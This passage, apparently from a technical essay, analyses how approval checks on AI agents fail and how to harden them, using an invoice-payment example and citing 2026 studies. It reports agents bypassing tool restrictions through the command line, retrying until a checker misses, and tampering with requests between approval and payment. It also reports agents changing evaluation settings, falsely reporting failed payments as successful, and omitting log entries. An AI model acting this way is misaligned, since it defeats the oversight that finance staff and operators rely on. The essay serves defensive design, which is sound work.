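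Agents already find ways around refusals, even without a hidden goal. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the restrictions on an agent's built-in tools did not cover its command line. For example, an agent that could not read a file with the built-in tool could print it with a command.

Repeated attempts also wear down a good check. If a checker catches 83% of wrong actions and its misses are independent, an agent that tries three different routes has a

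$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%$$

chance of getting one through. Auto mode stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which limits the number of attempts but still allows those three. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible, so an unlabelled tool offers no way around the check. A mislabelled one still does, and for the most damaging actions the safer course is to give the agent no key that could carry them out.

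## Where tampering remains possible

Holding an action for a check helps only if the validator sees the real action and the executor carries out that same action. An attacker, a software fault or the agent itself can cause either condition to fail at several points.

Suppose a company receives an invoice for $4,800 from its usual print shop. An agent reads the invoice, looks up the order and writes a payment request. A finance manager, acting as the validator, reads the agent's summary and approves the payment. The executor sends the request to the bank and reports the result, and the company's software adds an entry to its log.

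| Step | Possible tampering | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | A different bank account on the invoice | The account details already on file |
| Summarising | A wrong or missing payee, account or amount | A display built from the payment request itself |
| Waiting for release | A new request, new facts or a withdrawn approval | Another check at the moment of payment |
| Reporting | A false claim that the payment succeeded | The bank's own record |
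| Logging | A changed, missing or false entry | A saved fingerprint for changes, and the bank statement for the rest |

### A new bank account

The printer's real account ends in 2046. A criminal who has broken into the printer's email sends an invoice with an account ending in 7731 and a note that the printer has changed banks. The note contains no instructions for the agent, so a filter for planted instructions may miss it.

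Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested this kind of influence on shopping agents in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026). With a Gemini Flash-Lite model, a single factual claim in a product description, such as one about stock, moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of trials. The method worked on all 17 Google models they tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. Using a different model may therefore help, although buyers can't easily tell which models resist this influence.

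The company can compare the invoice with the account on file and confirm any change by calling a number it already had. This fails if the agent can edit the supplier file, because the agent could already have changed the printer's details using the same email, and the invoice would then match.

### A summary that leaves out the change

Suppose the agent's summary reads "Invoice from our regular printer, $4,800, matches the order." It doesn't mention the new account, perhaps because the agent overlooked it. A legitimate payment to account 2046 could have the same summary, so even a perfect validator couldn't tell the two payments apart from the summary alone.

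Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, asked 15 language models to act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that separate software had built from the actual tool call. In one test, the agent would have emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outside address. All 15 models approved this request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

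The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none for the description. Most of these refusals cited placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

Suppose, as in the earlier holding rule, that 2% of payments are wrong, a wrong one loses the full $4,800, and a right one is worth $200. Catching 30% of wrong payments prevents an average loss of about $29 per payment, and catching 98% prevents about $94. Refusing right payments costs an average of about $31 per payment if 16% are refused, or $4 if 2% are. The card is better in either case if the company's wrong payments resemble the harmful requests in the test.

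Kodathala and colleagues tested simulated approvers rather than people. Attacks with a false description succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's text and 3% of the time when a careful approver saw the card. But the card still included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. The card made no difference for a simulated approver who believed that explanation until the researchers removed it from the card.

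Some approval prompts offer no protection because they display whatever text the requesting software supplies. Kodathala and colleagues used the Model Context Protocol's standard form for requesting user input. They produced identical prompts for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments went through after approval.

Seeing more of the agent's reasoning can make the validator's verdicts less reliable. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' reasoning while leaving their actions and observations unchanged. This raised the false-positive rates of model judges by up to 90%.

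A card built from the request would show account 7731, but the manager would still have to know that the printer uses 2046. The validator therefore needs evidence that did not come through the agent, such as the supplier file, the original order and the delivery record. Kodathala and colleagues' system also flags first-time recipients, which would draw attention to the new account.

An agent that can change the validator's settings can alter its verdicts without submitting misleading output. In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that the incident targeted the automated systems that evaluate the models.

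### Between approval and payment

Suppose the manager approves the correct payment at 5 p.m. and the executor sends it at 9 the next morning. In those 16 hours, the agent could change the account number, the printer could cancel the invoice, or the manager could withdraw the approval. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks a condition and later acts as if it still held.

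In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first study of these faults in language-model agents. In 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls, they found 56 cases where an agent reads something and later relies on it being unchanged. This count shows how common the opportunity for tampering is, but not how often anyone exploits it.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces a fault in web-browsing agents to the few seconds the model takes to choose a click after the agent looks at a page. The page may change before the click arrives, and browsers give the agent no way to look and click in a single step. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this work found the fault in ten open-source browser agents. The survey lists only two papers on the subject, so the evidence is still thin.

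Approval failures have also reached released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, for instance because someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action that ran, so eliminating the delay between approval and execution would not have helped.

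Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in software for building agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could test for it, someone able to resume the paused agent, alter its stored history or add code to the approval process could change an action after it was approved.

Agents rarely notice that an approval has been withdrawn unless they are told. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals while five models were working. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two.

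A shorter gap gives good protection against accidental changes. If the facts behind an approval change at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance of a change during a gap of length $t$ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If a change occurs once every 100 days, a 16-hour gap has about a 0.7% chance of containing one, and a 0.07-second gap has a chance of less than one in 100 million. But attackers choose when to act, as traders did when they cancelled losing Polymarket trades before settlement. An attacker who can see when the check takes place may need only a fraction of a second.

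### Binding, re-checking and expiry

Binding limits an approval to one exact action, as in Cordon. When the manager approves, software takes a fingerprint of the payee, account, amount and invoice number. The executor pays only if

$$H(\text{request at release}) = H(\text{request approved}).$$

If the agent changes 2046 to 7731 overnight, the fingerprints no longer match and the payment stops. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests, substituting the request after approval always worked when approvals were not tied to an exact action, but never worked against their own system, which keeps a copy of the approved request and runs only that copy.

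Each approval must also work only once. In five of the audited mechanisms, restoring the agent's earlier saved state let the same approval run twice, which would pay the printer $9,600.

Binding takes little computing time. The system took 3.5 milliseconds to hold a request and 3.4 to verify the approval, excluding network delays and the time a person takes to approve the request. Setting it up takes more work, because someone has to define every field that each tool accepts. As with AGATE, any correction requires a new approval.

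The fingerprint stays the same even if the printer cancels the invoice or the manager withdraws the approval, so the system also needs to re-check both at release. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents whose permission to publish had been withdrawn. A service that checked only whether the target had changed published all 12 updates, while one that also re-checked the approval published none.

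The re-check has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose one manager approves the payment against the original order. The company then revises the order, and a second manager approves the same payment against the new version but later withdraws that approval. A service that checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches the current order would find both, even though no live approval covers the current order.

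Santos-Grueiro's system added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that every payment has to go through a service that can check and pay in one step. If the approval system is down, valid payments wait. If separate systems handle approval and payment, they can use single-use reservations like those described earlier. An ordinary bank probably won't support these, which leaves a short gap between the company's last check and the moment the bank accepts the payment.

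Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap between reading and acting from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds by merging the two tools into one. Merging the tools helps only where someone has identified the risky pair. Their automatic monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. Together with rewritten prompts, their defences reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence only from 12% to 8%.

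A short expiry limits the damage when a full re-check is impossible. *Approved Too Late* (2026) notes that earlier work on model-based checks does not estimate how long an approval stays valid. A 30-minute limit would stop the 9 a.m. payment, but the manager would have to approve it again in the morning. The limit would not stop a payment released after 20 minutes, even if the printer had cancelled the invoice after ten. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code users suggests that repeated requests also make people less careful, so the expiry shouldn't be much shorter than the normal wait for payment.

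### Google's signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a bound approval in signed documents called mandates. Google designed it for shopping, but the printer could in principle issue its invoice as an AP2 checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the steps when a person is present:

1. The printer signs a checkout that lists the job and the $4,800 price.
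2. A "trusted surface", a display that does not rely on a language model, shows the details to the manager.
3. The manager approves a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money. Both contain the fingerprint of the printer's checkout.
4. The provider of the payment credentials verifies the payment mandate before releasing them. The printer verifies the checkout mandate before completing the sale.

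A manager who will be away can instead sign open mandates that set limits, such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check them against the limits.

Mandates protect well against substituted approvals. Raising the price or attaching the payment mandate to another invoice breaks the match between fingerprints. Kodathala and colleagues tried several such attacks on AP2's reference code, and its checks rejected all of them. The signed documents can also serve as evidence in a dispute. By contrast, none of the ten agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited produces an approval record that an outsider can verify.

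But a signature does not show that the manager approved the right thing. The criminal could sign a false invoice as a merchant, and if the manager approved it, every signature would be valid. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, though on their own testbed because no complete public deployment existed. They conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

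AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on limits to contain the harm. One such limit, a list of permitted payees, would stop the payment to the criminal. But Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, and that the software treats an empty list as having no violations.

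The display is another weak point. Kodathala and colleagues found that the sample approval card shows a payee name that the merchant chooses, while the mandate is tied to a separate identifier. Two payees could therefore look the same to the manager.

Louck and colleagues propose a defence that ties each shopping cart to the listing the agent saw and each request for payment details to the user's session. It blocked attacks that altered the cart or fetched another user's payment details, with no false alarms. It couldn't detect when a factual claim had persuaded the agent to choose a more expensive product, because the cart still matched its listing. In such cases, the defence prompts the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise.

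These weaknesses may change as the protocol develops. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is basing its standards for agent payments partly on AP2.

### A payment that never happened

The agent could tell the finance team that the payment succeeded when the bank had rejected it. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, classes this as a "state false report". In one of its examples, the agent says it has submitted an order that is still a draft.

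An agent may make up a result when a tool doesn't clearly signal failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often agents stated values that their tools had not returned. With a prompt typical of real deployments, agents did so in 45.3% of cases where the tool returned "ok" but withheld the value for lack of permission. They never did so when the tool returned a server error or a timeout. The software that connects the agent to the bank should therefore return a clear error when a payment fails.

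Clear errors may not always prevent fabrication. In another experiment, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found fabrication in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. The paper's monitor can catch an agent that gives a value that appears in none of its tools' outputs, such as an invented payment number.

That monitor can't help if the executor itself returns a false result, as a compromised executor in LogAct could. The bank's record would expose both an invented success and a false result, if the company gets the record directly from the bank and not through the agent.

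### Changed, missing and false records

The log can be wrong in several ways even if the payment went through:

- **Changed:** the entry originally gave the correct amount, but somebody later edited $4,800 to $480.
- **Missing:** the log has no entry for the payment.
- **False:** the entry has always given account 2046, but the money went to 7731.

A tamper-evident log exposes a changed entry as long as outsiders have saved and compared the log's fingerprints. It can't reveal that an event was never recorded, or show that an entry was true when it was written.

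In a control experiment in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), a database confirmed each approval before saving it to disk. Crashes erased seven approvals or other decisions that the system had already sent out. The remaining hash chains were shorter, but all of them passed verification.

Shaw's remedy is to save each decision before sending it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. On one laptop, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for each customer, far more than a company needs for invoices.

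With this method, an approval in the log doesn't prove that the payment took place. In Shaw's tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the client and 4,548 arrived after its deadline. The method also can't record a payment made outside the system. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes this problem from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software omit a model's reply from its own log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The software's hash chain still verified in all 28. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs because it discarded replies it couldn't accept.

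Comparing an agent's log with a separate record detects tampering more reliably than carefully reading the log alone. In tests by Dai and colleagues, one of the best model readers detected 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. When the researchers compared each log with a record kept outside the agent's software, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

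For payments, the bank statement can serve as the separate record. The company should compare it with the log to find payments with no log entry, which point to missing records, and log entries with no payment, which point to false ones. If the amounts differ, a saved fingerprint of the log entry can show whether somebody changed it later or it was wrong from the start.

The comparison is complete only if every payment has to appear on the statement. If the agent also has a company credit card, the company needs the card statement too. Security engineers call the general requirement complete mediation, which means that no action can bypass the component that checks and records it.

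*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an auditor can never confirm that every payment had approval if the agent could make an unapproved payment without changing any independent record the auditor sees. The auditor would see the same evidence whether or not such a payment existed. Disproving the claim is easier, because a single payment with no approval is enough, as long as the approval records are complete.
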